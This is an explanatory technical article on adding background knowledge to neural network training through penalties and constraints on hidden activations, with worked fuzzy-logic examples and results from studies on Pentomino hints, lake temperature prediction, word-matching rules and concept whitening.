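# Regularising neural networks' hidden activations to agree with background knowledge

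## Constraining a network's hidden values with background knowledge

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which engineers fit to examples until the function performs some task, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Between the input and the answer, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations. Ordinary training constrains these numbers only indirectly, through the answers they lead to. Some methods constrain them directly, using facts people know before training starts, such as that every dog is an animal, that denser water lies deeper, or that no traffic light is red and green at once. The network's designer can add a penalty to the training that grows as the hidden activations depart from those facts.

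The practical reason for adding background knowledge is that networks learn such facts slowly and incompletely from examples. In *A fuzzy loss for ontology classification*, Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car in which a network labels the objects on the road and a hand-written program uses the labels to steer. If the network labels one light both red and green, the program may have no rule for the case. The designers know that a light can't be both, but without a penalty or some other device, the network has to learn this from pictures of traffic lights.

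These methods have no settled name. "Knowledge-consistency regularisation" is a fair description (regularisation means steering training away from unwanted solutions that fit the examples), but similar phrases have other meanings. *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses "knowledge consistency" for agreement between two networks, which it tests by how much of one network's intermediate layer can be reconstructed from the other's. *Cross-View Consistency Regularisation for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) summarises the usual meaning of "consistency regularisation", which is that a network should represent an image the same way after it is cropped or flipped. The "Adaptive Knowledge Consistency" of *Adaptive Consistency Regularization for Semi-Supervised Transfer Learning* (2021) keeps a new network's features close to those of an older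 one. None of these compares a network with facts that people knew beforehand. The plainer term "knowledge penalty" avoids the confusion.

### From activations to concepts

A neural network computes in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero.

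Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) briefly explain training in their paper on the programming language DeepProbLog. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. For each small batch of examples, the training program computes the outputs, the loss and the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with another batch. The program computes the gradient from the last layer back to the first using the chain rule, which only works if every operation along the way is differentiable. A designer can also attach a second loss to a middle layer, and its gradient will adjust the parameters of that layer and the layers before it.

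The second loss cannot apply a rule about dogs and animals directly to a single activation, because one activation on its own seldom has an obvious meaning. The rule needs concepts, which are properties that people can name and label, such as "striped" or "red light". It also needs a concept reading for each one, which is a number estimated from the hidden activations that indicates whether or how strongly the concept is present.

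*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys the ways of finding a concept vector. To find one for "striped", a researcher feeds the network pictures with and without stripes, records one layer's activations for each, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space. How far an activation lies along that direction indicates how striped the picture is. The researcher can also move an activation slightly along the vector and check whether the network's output probability for "zebra" rises.

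A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's hidden activations. Lee and colleagues use the term only for classifiers with several classes, often linguistic ones such as parts of speech, and discuss two-class classifiers under concept vectors, though both work in much the same way. They also relay the warning that, because the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, it may pick up a correlation between activations and concept that the network never uses. If so, a penalty that makes two probes agree changes their outputs but perhaps not how the network reaches its answer.

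### The objective, and where the penalty acts

Most of the methods share one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation of the known relations

The task loss is the ordinary one. The violation is computed from the concept readings. It is zero when they fit the background knowledge and grows the more they conflict with it. The weight λ sets how much the violation counts relative to the task loss. When λ is zero, the knowledge has no effect, and when it is very high, the network will satisfy the relations even if its answers get worse.

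Theory gives little guidance on how to set that weight. He, Dai and Li (2022) minimise the same sum in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, with λ set to 0.7 in one experiment and 0.002 in another. Flügel and colleagues, who penalise two types of relation, chose weights of 0.01 for one and 100 for the other after preliminary runs. The violation term can be computed without labels, since a network can contradict itself on an unlabelled picture. The penalty can therefore draw on data that the task loss cannot use.

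The survey *Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader version of the formula, with separately weighted terms for constraints on the inputs, the outputs and the function the network learns. This version has no separate term for hidden layers, although where the penalty acts makes a large difference.

Background knowledge is easiest to apply at the output, because training labels more or less fix what each output stands for. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises the negative logarithm of the probability that they satisfy a given rule, for example that exactly one class applies.

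A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which every neuron stands for one labelled concept, and the rest of the network computes its answer from that layer. Training it requires concept labels as well as task labels. Concept labels are expensive, although Lee and colleagues describe later versions that take their list of concepts from a knowledge base or a language model. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) uses much sparser labels, each covering a whole sequence of events rather than a single concept. A separate loss, the average negative logarithm of each rule's truth value, helps the network learn the concepts. A bottleneck may also leak if information can bypass the labelled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives its language model a second, unlabelled component for whatever the known concepts miss. A further loss is then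 needed to stop that component from duplicating the known concepts.

The last case is ordinary hidden layers, in which no neuron has an assigned meaning. The penalty then applies either to what a probe or concept vector reads from the activations, or to the activations themselves. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) adds a weighted term to the classification loss that aligns chosen layers with the directions of clinical concepts. It derives these directions from images made by pasting patches that show the concept onto healthy scans. The approach is attractive mainly because it leaves the architecture unchanged, but the meaning of a reading then depends entirely on the probe or the direction.

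All of these penalties are soft constraints. A violation adds a penalty, but training may still allow it if it reduces the task loss by more. A hard constraint makes the violation impossible. One can be imposed by building the rules into the structure of the network, as the KBANN system did around 1990 by turning a set of logical rules into a fixed layout of neurons and connections. Dash and colleagues note the drawback that KBANN could refine its initial rules but could not discover new ones. The language model with the concept layer also has a hard constraint, since every output is by construction a linear function of concept activations. This constrains how the model uses its concepts but doesn't guarantee that an active concept is present in the text.

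A third option is to correct the outputs afterwards, for instance by setting all but the highest of several incompatible ones to zero. Flügel and colleagues concede that this would probably reduce accuracy only slightly in their case. They prefer the penalty because they want to reuse the trained network for other tasks, and correcting the outputs doesn't change the network itself.

### Every dog is an animal

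Ordinary logic doesn't help gradient descent, because each statement is either true or false, and a slight change to a parameter usually leaves its truth value the same. Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true) and replaces the logical connectives with arithmetic. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. "a and b" can be defined in several ways, which all match ordinary logic when a and b are 0 or 1 but differ in between. The product form is a × b, and the Łukasiewicz form is max(0, a + b − 1).

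The rule "every dog is an animal" fails only when something is a dog and not an animal. Flügel and colleagues use the fuzzy truth value of "dog and not an animal" as the penalty. Suppose a network's readings for a picture are 0.9 for dog and 0.6 for animal. "Not an animal" then has the value 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The product form gives a penalty of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the Łukasiewicz form gives 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3.

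The semantic loss is closely related to the product penalty. It adds up the probabilities of the combinations that the rule permits: dog and animal (0.54), animal but not dog (0.06), and neither (0.04). The sum is 0.64, which is 1 minus the product penalty, and the loss is its negative logarithm, about 0.45. Flügel and colleagues derive this relation in general but object to the probabilistic interpretation because it multiplies the values for dog and animal as though they were independent, even though the rule makes them dependent.

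The penalty affects training through its gradient. In the product form, the gradient is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for dog and −0.9 for animal, so the penalty falls when the dog reading falls or the animal reading rises. A step of size 0.1 would take dog from 0.9 to 0.86 and animal from 0.6 to 0.69, reducing the penalty from 0.36 to about 0.27. The animal reading changes more, which seems right for a picture that very probably shows a dog. In a real network, training changes the readings indirectly, by changing the parameters, so they wouldn't move by exactly these amounts.

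The Łukasiewicz penalty is the dog reading minus the animal reading when that difference is positive, and zero otherwise. Its gradients are 1 for the dog reading and −1 for the animal reading, and both vanish once the animal reading reaches the dog reading. With equal steps, the two readings would meet at 0.75 and stay there, although the product penalty would still be 0.19 at that point. The table gives a few more cases.

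| Dog reading | Animal reading | Product penalty | Gradient for dog | Gradient for animal | Łukasiewicz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Disjointness, the relation between things that exclude each other, works in the same way. "No light is both red and green" fails when a light is red and green, so the product penalty is red × green. With readings of 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green, the penalty is 0.56 (0.5 in the Łukasiewicz form). The gradient for each colour equals the other colour's reading, 0.7 for red and 0.8 for green, so the lower reading, green, falls faster. The penalty reaches zero when either reading does, even if both are zero and the network recognises no colour.

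### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

The last row of the table shows the same difficulty for the dog. When the dog reading is 0, the penalty is 0 whatever the animal reading is. In logic, a rule of the form "if A then B" is called vacuously true when A is false. A network can therefore lower its penalty either by recognising the animal or by ceasing to recognise the dog.

Denying a rule's premise is sometimes correct. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) considers the rule "all ravens are black" and a network that classifies an object as a raven that is not black. The network may be wrong about the colour, the bird or both, or the object may be one of the rare white ravens. Because the world contains far more non-black things that are not ravens than it contains ravens, the most likely single explanation is that the object is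 not a raven, and then lowering the raven value is the right correction. But the formula does not take these frequencies into account. The paper notes that gradient descent on the product form, starting from 0.6 for raven and 0.5 for black, could end at 0.3 for raven and 1 for black. The raven value would then have helped raise the black value to certainty while itself falling by half.

They also measured how the gradient was split between the rules' premises and conclusions. They trained a network on handwritten digits with labels for 1% of the images, plus rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". In the product form, only 8% of the gradient went to the conclusions, and the rest pushed premises down. Pushing a premise down was correct 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because two random digits are almost never both zeros. Even so, the product form raised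 accuracy to 96.5%, from 95.2% without the rules. The Łukasiewicz form split its gradient evenly and reached 94.9%, slightly worse than using no rules.

This tendency, which He et al. call implication bias, can also damage a network's predictions. They demonstrated this with four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, in which all blue points are circles and all circles are blue. They gave the network labels for shape only, and a single rule, either "blue implies circle" or the reverse. At the start, the network predicted the colours correctly. After training with the penalty, it no longer predicted blue for any point, and in one of the two runs it also got shapes wrong, although it had labels for those. The third row of the table shows why. Most points are neither blue nor circular. Each of these adds only a small penalty, but its gradient acts almost entirely on the premise,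 and together these gradients outweigh those from the few points to which the rule applies.

Hierarchies such as dog and animal also push a network towards never predicting the subclass, because it has fewer members than the class above it and ignoring it barely hurts task performance. Flügel and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network to sort molecules into 997 classes from the ChEBI ontology, a formal catalogue of chemical kinds, under 19,308 "is a" relations and 31,416 disjointness relations. Where the network did predict the subclass, the rate of "is a" violations fell from 0.31% to about 0.003%. Disjointness violations disappeared.

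Accuracy fell, however. The macro-F1 score, which combines wrong and missed predictions and counts rare and common classes equally, averaged 0.65 without the penalty, 0.59 with the product form and about 0.39 with the Łukasiewicz form, whose training had become unstable. Scores fell mainly for small classes. Denial probably explains only part of the drop, because the network did not make fewer predictions overall. It stopped predicting some classes and made more predictions of others that were consistent but wrong.

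Both groups propose fixes that change the gradient but not the rule. Flügel et al. reshape the penalty so that, at a full violation, the gradient on the superclass is four times that on the subclass. This balanced version brought macro-F1 back to 0.64 with negligible loss of consistency. He et al. reduce the influence of examples whose penalty is already small, either by dropping those below a threshold or by squaring every penalty.

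The benefit of the second repair depends heavily on the rules. In one task, the network classified photographs from ten categories, with each category standing for a digit and the images arranged into correct sums. With one labelled image per category, accuracy was 19% with the ordinary fuzzy penalty, 68% with the semantic loss and 86% with the best repaired penalty. Another task had 100 classes and rules of the dog-and-animal kind, such as "a shark is a fish". With one label per class, accuracy there was 23.0% without any rules and 23.6% with the best repaired penalty. An addition rule can help identify which digit the network misread, while knowing that something is a fish does little to narrow down which fish it is.

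The problem persists in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, which reports poor solutions where a rule's premise is false everywhere and adds a term that keeps concept readings from settling at 0 or 1 too early in training. A network that calls everything an animal also never breaks the rule, because the rule's conclusion is then always true. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measures how often an active concept such as "school" comes with its parent "building". It compares only models with similar numbers of active concepts, because a model that activated every concept would score 100%.

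### Interpretability, reliability and generalisation

Proponents of knowledge penalties make three claims for them, often together. The first is that hidden values become easier to interpret, meaning that a reading for "dog" tracks dogs and the network uses that reading. Researchers usually test the tracking with concept recovery, which compares the readings with the true concepts and does not measure task accuracy. The second is that the network becomes more reliable, giving fewer wrong or contradictory answers on the kind of data it trained on. The third is that it generalises better and keeps its performance under distribution shift, when later data differ from the training data.

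Success on one of these is weak evidence for the others. A program that corrects the outputs removes every contradiction but makes the hidden values no easier to understand. A probe can accurately read a concept that the network doesn't use to produce its answer. A network can also answer correctly and obey every rule while its hidden values represent the wrong concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Even consistency and accuracy, which are both part of reliability, diverged in the ChEBI results.

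Flügel and colleagues also trained one version of their network with 200,000 additional unlabelled molecules and tested it on a separate collection of hazardous chemicals. It broke the "is a" relations there about once in 100,000 opportunities, compared with roughly 7 in 1,000 for the network without a penalty, so its consistency carried over to unfamiliar molecules. On the labelled test set, however, its macro-F1 was only 0.50, compared with 0.65 for the unpenalised network. The hazardous chemicals had no class labels, so the experiment could not show whether the network's consistent answers about them were correct.

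## Early experiments: hints about shapes, water density and word matches

Researchers put background knowledge into hidden layers in three experiments published between 2013 and 2019, well before anyone trained the ChEBI classifier. One experiment gave a network labels for its hidden values, another forced a hidden value to obey an inequality, and the third used rules to raise or lower particular hidden values. All three also varied the amount of training data, so their results help to show whether background knowledge does anything that more examples wouldn't.

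### Labels for shapes

The earliest of the three experiments used a puzzle that people solve easily. In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2013) generated black-and-white 64-by-64-pixel images, each containing three Pentominoes, which are small shapes like Tetris pieces. Each shape could appear in any of four rotations and either of two sizes. The network had to decide whether all three shapes were of the same kind. Each training image had one yes-or-no label, so random guessing would give an error of 50%.

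The lower part of the network processed the image in 64 square patches and produced 11 numbers for each, enough for ten kinds of shape and an empty patch. The upper part computed the yes-or-no answer from all 704 numbers. In the version with hints, the researchers first trained the lower part to identify the shape in each patch, using a label for every patch, and then trained the upper part on the yes-or-no question. The version without hints had the same layout, but they trained both parts together on the yes-or-no labels alone, so the 11 numbers did not have to correspond to shapes.

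| Training images | Test error with hints | Test error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

The network without hints made no errors on its training images at any of these sizes. It had memorised them without learning a method that worked on new ones. Most other learning programs did even worse on new images. Decision trees, support vector machines and several kinds of neural network had error rates that stayed close to 50%, and the best of them, a convolutional network, had an error rate of 44.6% with 80,000 training images.

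One network did partly learn the task without hints (the 12.4% in the table), but it also had background knowledge built in. Its patches coincided exactly with the blocks in which the image generator placed the shapes, so no shape ever crossed the edge of a patch. The hints also contained much more information than the table shows, because the table counts images rather than labels. With hints, each image had 64 patch labels as well as its yes-or-no label. For 40,000 images, that makes 2.56 million additional labels, although most were "empty".

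Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) report control experiments in the journal version of *Knowledge Matters* that help explain why the hints worked. In one, they replaced each patch with the correct name of its shape, and a network with a single hidden layer quickly learned the task without error. In another, they gave each combination of shape, rotation and size its own code, 80 in all, so the network had to learn which eight codes belonged to the same shape. An ordinary network with two hidden layers still got 22.5% of the answers wrong, though a different type of network solved the task after a long period without progress. In a third experiment, they kept the 80 codes but counted two shapes as the same only if their rotation and size also matched. The network no longer had to ignore rotation and size, yet the ordinary network still got 25.8% wrong. The difficulty therefore seems to depend mainly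 on the number of different codes, which naming the shapes reduces from 80 to ten.

The network needed very little training with hints. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, the test error was still 39%. The researchers then continued training with the yes-or-no labels alone, and by the 18th pass the test error was zero. The hints had apparently given the network a good starting point for ordinary training.

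They also tried training on both kinds of label at once, with a combined loss:

total loss = λ × hint loss + (1 − λ) × task loss

The weight λ started at 1 and fell to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. The formula is close to that of a knowledge penalty, except that its extra term compares hidden values with labels instead of a known relation. With this term, the network learned faster and reached a lower loss on held-out images.

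Gülçehre and Bengio took these results as support for an idea about human culture, that people seldom discover abstract concepts on their own and depend on hints from others. The argument relies on the puzzle being very hard to learn without hints, and the evidence for that weakened over time. By 2016 they had reduced the error without hints to 6.7%, using 80,000 images and a larger hidden layer. But another network without hints still had an error of 27.5% after more than a million fresh images, which suggested that more data alone would not be enough. They left open whether a network without hints could reach zero error with more time or a different design.

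In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) trained a small general-purpose network on 486,000 images, without patches or hints, and it solved the puzzle completely. The network had 98.5% fewer parameters than the larger network of 2016. They report an error of 1% with the 80,000-image training set.

Ramapuram and Webb mainly changed the training method, including by adding batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit's values over a batch of examples to keep them in a similar range. Gülçehre and Bengio had already used a similar step between the two parts of their network, and had found that even the version with hints failed without it. Training time also mattered. When Ramapuram and Webb rebuilt the older network, it began to make progress after more than 1,000 passes through the data, while the main runs without hints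 in *Knowledge Matters* had lasted only twenty.

Hints were therefore unnecessary for this puzzle, although they made it much quicker to learn. Ramapuram and Webb then designed a harder puzzle, in which the network must decide whether all the symbols in an image can be sorted into matching pairs. With eight symbols of four kinds, ResNet-34, a standard image network, reached only 79% accuracy, while their own network, TypeNet, reached 100%. TypeNet learns a set of types and adds up, across the whole image, how strongly each location matches each type. They chose this design after checking that a simple network could solve the puzzle when given the count of each symbol. TypeNet needs no labels for the symbols, but its designers used their understanding of the puzzle to decide what kind of hidden value would be useful. Even TypeNet did not fully solve the version with 14 symbols of seven kinds.

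### Density that increases with depth

Physics can supply knowledge about hidden values without hand labelling. In *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (2019), Daw, Thomas and colleagues predicted the temperature of lake water at different depths from data such as the weather and the date. Their network first estimates the water's density, then uses it to predict the temperature.

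They relied on two physical facts. One is a formula for the density of water Z, in kilograms per cubic metre, at a temperature of Y degrees Celsius:

Z = 1000 × (1 − (Y + 288.9414) × (Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963)))

Water's density peaks at 1000 kg/m³ near 4 °C and is about 998.2 kg/m³ at 20 °C. Density also never decreases with depth, because denser water sinks. If a network predicts 12 °C at one depth and 13 °C just below it, its predictions imply that lighter water lies under heavier water.

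The network is a modified LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. Here the sequence runs down the lake from the surface to the bottom. At each depth, the network computes an increment δ and adds it to the density from the depth above:

density at this depth = density at the depth above + δ, where δ = max(0, s)

Here s is the value that the preceding layers compute. Since δ is never negative, the hidden density cannot fall whatever values training gives the parameters, so this is a hard constraint. Two more small layers then compute the temperature from the density and the other input data. The designers couldn't calculate temperature from density with the formula alone, because water at 0 °C has almost the same density as water at about 8 °C, and the network has to learn which temperature applies.

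A second loss ties the hidden number to density by comparing it with the density that the formula gives for each measured temperature. The inequality alone would not do this, because a network that stored depth there instead would also satisfy it perfectly. Like the Pentomino network with hints, the lake model trains a hidden value on extra labels, but these are much easier to obtain because the formula computes them from temperatures that the researchers already have.

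Daw and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary LSTM of similar size and with another LSTM whose loss penalised predictions in which density decreased with depth. To estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction many times while randomly switching off units in the trained network. They switched off each unit with a probability of 20%. A wide spread among the predictions indicates high uncertainty. The table gives results for single predictions and for the average of 100, all with 40% of the training data. Inconsistency is the share of pairs of neighbouring depths between which the predicted density falls with depth.

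| Lake | Network | Error, single (°C) | Error, average (°C) | Inconsistency, single | Inconsistency, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendota | Ordinary LSTM | 2.25 | 1.63 | 32% | 10% |
| Mendota | LSTM with penalty | 2.30 | 1.62 | 34% | 12% |
| Mendota | Built-in density | 2.09 | 1.63 | 1% | 0% |
| Falling Creek | Ordinary LSTM | 2.96 | 2.27 | 28% | 7% |
| Falling Creek | LSTM with penalty | 2.84 | 2.12 | 27% | 8% |
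| Falling Creek | Built-in density | 2.19 | 1.88 | 0% | 0% |

The built-in constraint removed nearly all the inconsistency at both lakes. The 1% that remains at Lake Mendota in Wisconsin probably comes from the last layers, which turn density into temperature and have no constraint. The error fell clearly at Falling Creek, a small reservoir in Virginia. But at Mendota, the averaged predictions were no more accurate than the ordinary LSTM's, and the difference for single predictions was within the variation between training runs.

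The uncertainty estimates also improved. On one October day at Mendota, the measured temperatures below 10 metres lay inside the error bars of the network with built-in density, but outside those of the other two networks. Over all the test dates, its error bars were slightly too wide, which Daw and colleagues reasonably regard as safer than the slightly too narrow error bars of the other two.

The penalty achieved almost nothing in this comparison. The paper's explanation is that dropout disturbs the network enough to undo the consistency the penalty had taught it, whereas the increments cannot become negative under any disturbance. That is plausible, but every figure in the table comes from networks with dropout switched on, so the table does not show how well the penalty worked before dropout disturbed the network. The penalty also applied only to the outputs. The network with built-in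 density had both the constraint and the density labels, and the comparison does not separate their effects. All three networks, including the ordinary LSTM, also received the temperature predictions of a conventional physical lake model as inputs, so the results show what built-in density adds to a network that already has a good deal of physics available.

### Rules for matching words

People can state rules of thumb, but no formula, for how the words of a question relate to those of its answer. For example, if a question asks which Roman general "is known for writing prose", the word "author" in a passage is a good clue. Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, added such rules to BiDAF, an existing network that finds the answer to a question in a paragraph.

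BiDAF computes attention weights, which are hidden values that indicate how strongly each word of the question matches each word of the paragraph. Li and Srikumar call hidden units with a known meaning "named neurons" and treat their values as fuzzy truth values. Their simplest rule is:

related(i, j) → aligned(i, j)

If ConceptNet, a public database of links between words, lists paragraph word i and question word j as related, the network should match them. The rule changes how the layer computes its values:

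y = g(Wx + ρ × d(z))

Wx is the score the layer would compute without the rule, and g turns scores into attention weights. The term d(z) is the truth value of the rule's premise, and ρ sets the rule's strength. In this task ρ was 2, so the rule added 2 to the score of each related pair.

Suppose "writing" could match either "author" or "Consul" in the paragraph, and both have a score of 0. The weights must add up to 1, so each is 0.5. If ConceptNet links only "author" to "writing", the score of "author" rises to 2 and its weight to e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. The rule is soft because a high enough score for "Consul" would still outweigh it. An infinite ρ would make it a hard constraint.

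A more cautious version of the rule applies only to the extent that the network already matches the two words. Its premise is "related and aligned", which Li and Srikumar compute with the Łukasiewicz "and". In the example, this gives 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the score of "author" rises by 1 instead of 2, and its weight becomes about 0.73.

This method adds no term for violations to the loss, so the network cannot reduce a penalty by denying a rule's premise, which is the main weakness of fuzzy-logic penalties. The rule also remains part of the network after training and affects every later answer, whereas a penalty acts only during training. However, a rule has to follow the direction of the computation, from earlier neurons to later ones. If a rule points backwards, the designer can often replace "if B then A" with the logically equivalent "if not A then not B".

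The method adds connections to an existing network but no new parameters, unlike KBANN, which built the whole network from rules. Dash and colleagues contrast it with systems that first convert relations into a list of true-or-false inputs, which can become extremely long. For the simplest rule, however, Li and Srikumar acknowledge that the effect is essentially the same as giving the network word relatedness as an extra input feature. An improvement in the answers shows that this information is useful, but not that the attention weights now correspond to real matches between words.

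They tested the method on two more tasks. In natural language inference, a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The rules again matched related words, and another rule lowered the score for "follows" if some important word had no match. In text chunking, a network divides sentences into phrases. Its rules concerned only the output labels, for example that a noun can't be part of a verb phrase, so this task tests the method but not the use of knowledge in hidden layers.

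### What happens as the data grow

Li and Srikumar trained each network on different shares of the available data and averaged three runs for each result. The table shows results for the simple matching rule in question answering, the cautious one in inference, and all the label rules in chunking. Question-answering scores measure the overlap between the network's answer and the correct one, and the other scores are accuracies. The last column compares the gain with the distance from the original score to 100.

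| Task | Share of training data | Score without rules | Score with rules | Gain | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10% | 57.5 | 61.5 | 4.0 | 9% |
| Question answering | 20% | 65.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 4% |
| Question answering | 100% | 75.7 | 77.4 | 1.7 | 7% |
| Inference | 1% | 61.2 | 63.9 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Inference | 2% | 66.5 | 69.8 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Inference | 5% | 73.4 | 76.6 | 3.2 | 12% |
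| Inference | 10% | 78.9 | 80.4 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Inference | 100% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Chunking | 5% | 87.2 | 88.9 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Chunking | 10% | 89.1 | 90.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Chunking | 20% | 90.9 | 92.1 | 1.2 | 13% |
| Chunking | 40% | 92.5 | 93.4 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Chunking | 100% | 94.1 | 94.8 | 0.7 | 12% |

In all three tasks, the gain was smaller with the full data than with the smallest share. In chunking, this is mostly because fewer errors were left to correct. The rules removed 13% of the errors with the smallest share and 12% with the full data. Inference was the only task in which the rule stopped helping.

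The difference may be due to how often the rules are true. The chunking rules follow fairly directly from what the labels mean, so they can remain useful however much data there is. Matching related words is a rule of thumb, and a network with enough examples can learn when to ignore it. The results for the least reliable rule, which concerns unmatched words, fit this explanation. Li and Srikumar found many counterexamples to it, yet it raised accuracy by up to 1.4 points when the network had 10% of the data or less. With all the data, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, too little to mean much by itself.

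The percentages also refer to datasets of very different sizes. The inference data contain over half a million examples and the question-answering data fewer than 90,000. The matching rule added 1.7 points in question answering with all the data, close to the 1.5 points it added in inference with a tenth of the data. It might have stopped helping in question answering too if there had been several times as many questions.

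Accuracy likewise improved more at the lake with less data, Falling Creek, which had 7,588 temperature measurements in total, compared with 35,213 at Mendota. The lakes differ in other ways, but Daw and colleagues also varied the amount of training data within each lake. Their network had the lowest error for single predictions at every training-set size, and at Falling Creek its error rose the most slowly as they removed data.

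On the Pentomino task, by contrast, hints helped most with 40,000 images. They reduced the error by 18 percentage points with 20,000 images, by 33 with 40,000 and by 12 with 80,000. The gain was probably smaller at 20,000 than at 40,000 because the hints trained only the lower part of the network. The upper part still had to learn how to compare shapes from the yes-or-no labels, and 20,000 labels were probably too few. Knowledge about one step of a task may help little until the network has enough data to learn the other steps.

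Ordinary text, like labelled examples for the task, can replace a rule. Li and Srikumar also gave BiDAF word representations from ELMo, a language network already trained on a large amount of such text. With 10% of the questions, ELMo raised the score from 57.5 to 71.8, compared with a gain of 4 points from the rule. Adding the rule to ELMo raised the score by another 1.2 points, but by only 0.2 with all the questions. ELMo had presumably already learned from its text much of what ConceptNet records about related words. Present language models train on far more text than ELMo did, so a rule of this kind has less to add.

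In his dissertation, *Neural Learning with Logic for Data Efficiency*, Li (2022) still presents rules mainly as a way to learn from fewer labels. But he also proposes using them to measure how often a network's answers contradict one another. This test needs no further labels, and it can reveal faults in a network even where adding the rules would no longer improve its accuracy.

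## Giving each concept its own direction, and testing what the direction means

The lake model reserved a hidden value for density, and BiDAF already had hidden values for word matches. Most hidden layers have no value assigned to a known concept. To find "airplane" in an image network, a researcher usually trains the network first and then looks for a concept vector, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that a single direction will capture the concept. With two other methods, researchers choose the direction in advance and train the layer to represent the concept along it. This would also give a knowledge penalty a more clearly defined quantity to constrain.

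### Turning the axes towards concepts

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) gives two reasons why a concept vector found after training can mislead. If all the activations lie far from zero on the same side, the vectors for airplanes, beds and people point in nearly the same direction, because each mostly points towards the data as a whole. Subtracting the mean solves this, but the activations may also form an elongated cloud, in which unrelated concepts still lie in similar directions.

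Suppose that two hidden values each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images, with a correlation of 0.8. The average picture of a bed lies at (2, 1) and the average picture of a person at (1, 2), so the directions from the origin to these two points are only about 37° apart. Whitening rescales the points for all images so that they have the same spread in every direction. Here the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal on which both values rise together and 0.2 at right angles to it, so whitening shrinks the spread along the diagonal and stretches it at right angles. Afterwards, the bed and person directions are exactly 90° apart, though real concepts are seldom exactly perpendicular after whitening.

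The whole operation is:

new activations = Qᵀ W (z − μ)

Here z is the layer's activations and μ is their mean. W is the whitening matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a measure of how the hidden values vary together. Q is a rotation. Rotating whitened activations leaves them whitened, so Chen and colleagues can choose Q to suit the concepts. They look for the Q that gives airplane pictures the highest average value on one axis, bed pictures the highest on another, and so on. The axes must stay at right angles, so they cannot all align with the same feature.

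Training alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on its main task for 20 batches, with the rotation fixed. The second turns the axes slightly using a separate set of labelled concept pictures, with everything else fixed. The concept pictures therefore never directly change the layers that compute z. The method uses them to find the best available axis for "airplane", not to teach the network to recognise airplanes.

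Concept whitening can replace a batch-normalisation layer in a trained network. Chen and colleagues did this in four networks that classify photographs by type of place, then trained each for one more pass through the data. They used three concepts at a time, drawn from a collection of 80 kinds of object. The table gives the share of photographs for which the network's top answer was correct.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
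|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Whitening hardly changed accuracy, but it made the activations for different concepts much less similar. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations for pictures of different concepts, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a late layer of ResNet18, the average was about 0.74 in the original network and 0.05 after whitening. They also trained a network with an extra loss that used some of its hidden values to classify the concepts, much as hints trained the Pentomino network. Its average similarity was still about 0.74, so labels for hidden values can make concepts recognisable without giving them separate directions.

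The purity of an axis is the probability that a picture with the axis's concept scores higher on it than a picture without the concept. Random scores would give 0.5. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, the purity was 0.99 for airplane, 0.91 for bed and 0.97 for person. For most of the 14 concepts compared, whitened axes were purer than concept vectors found after training.

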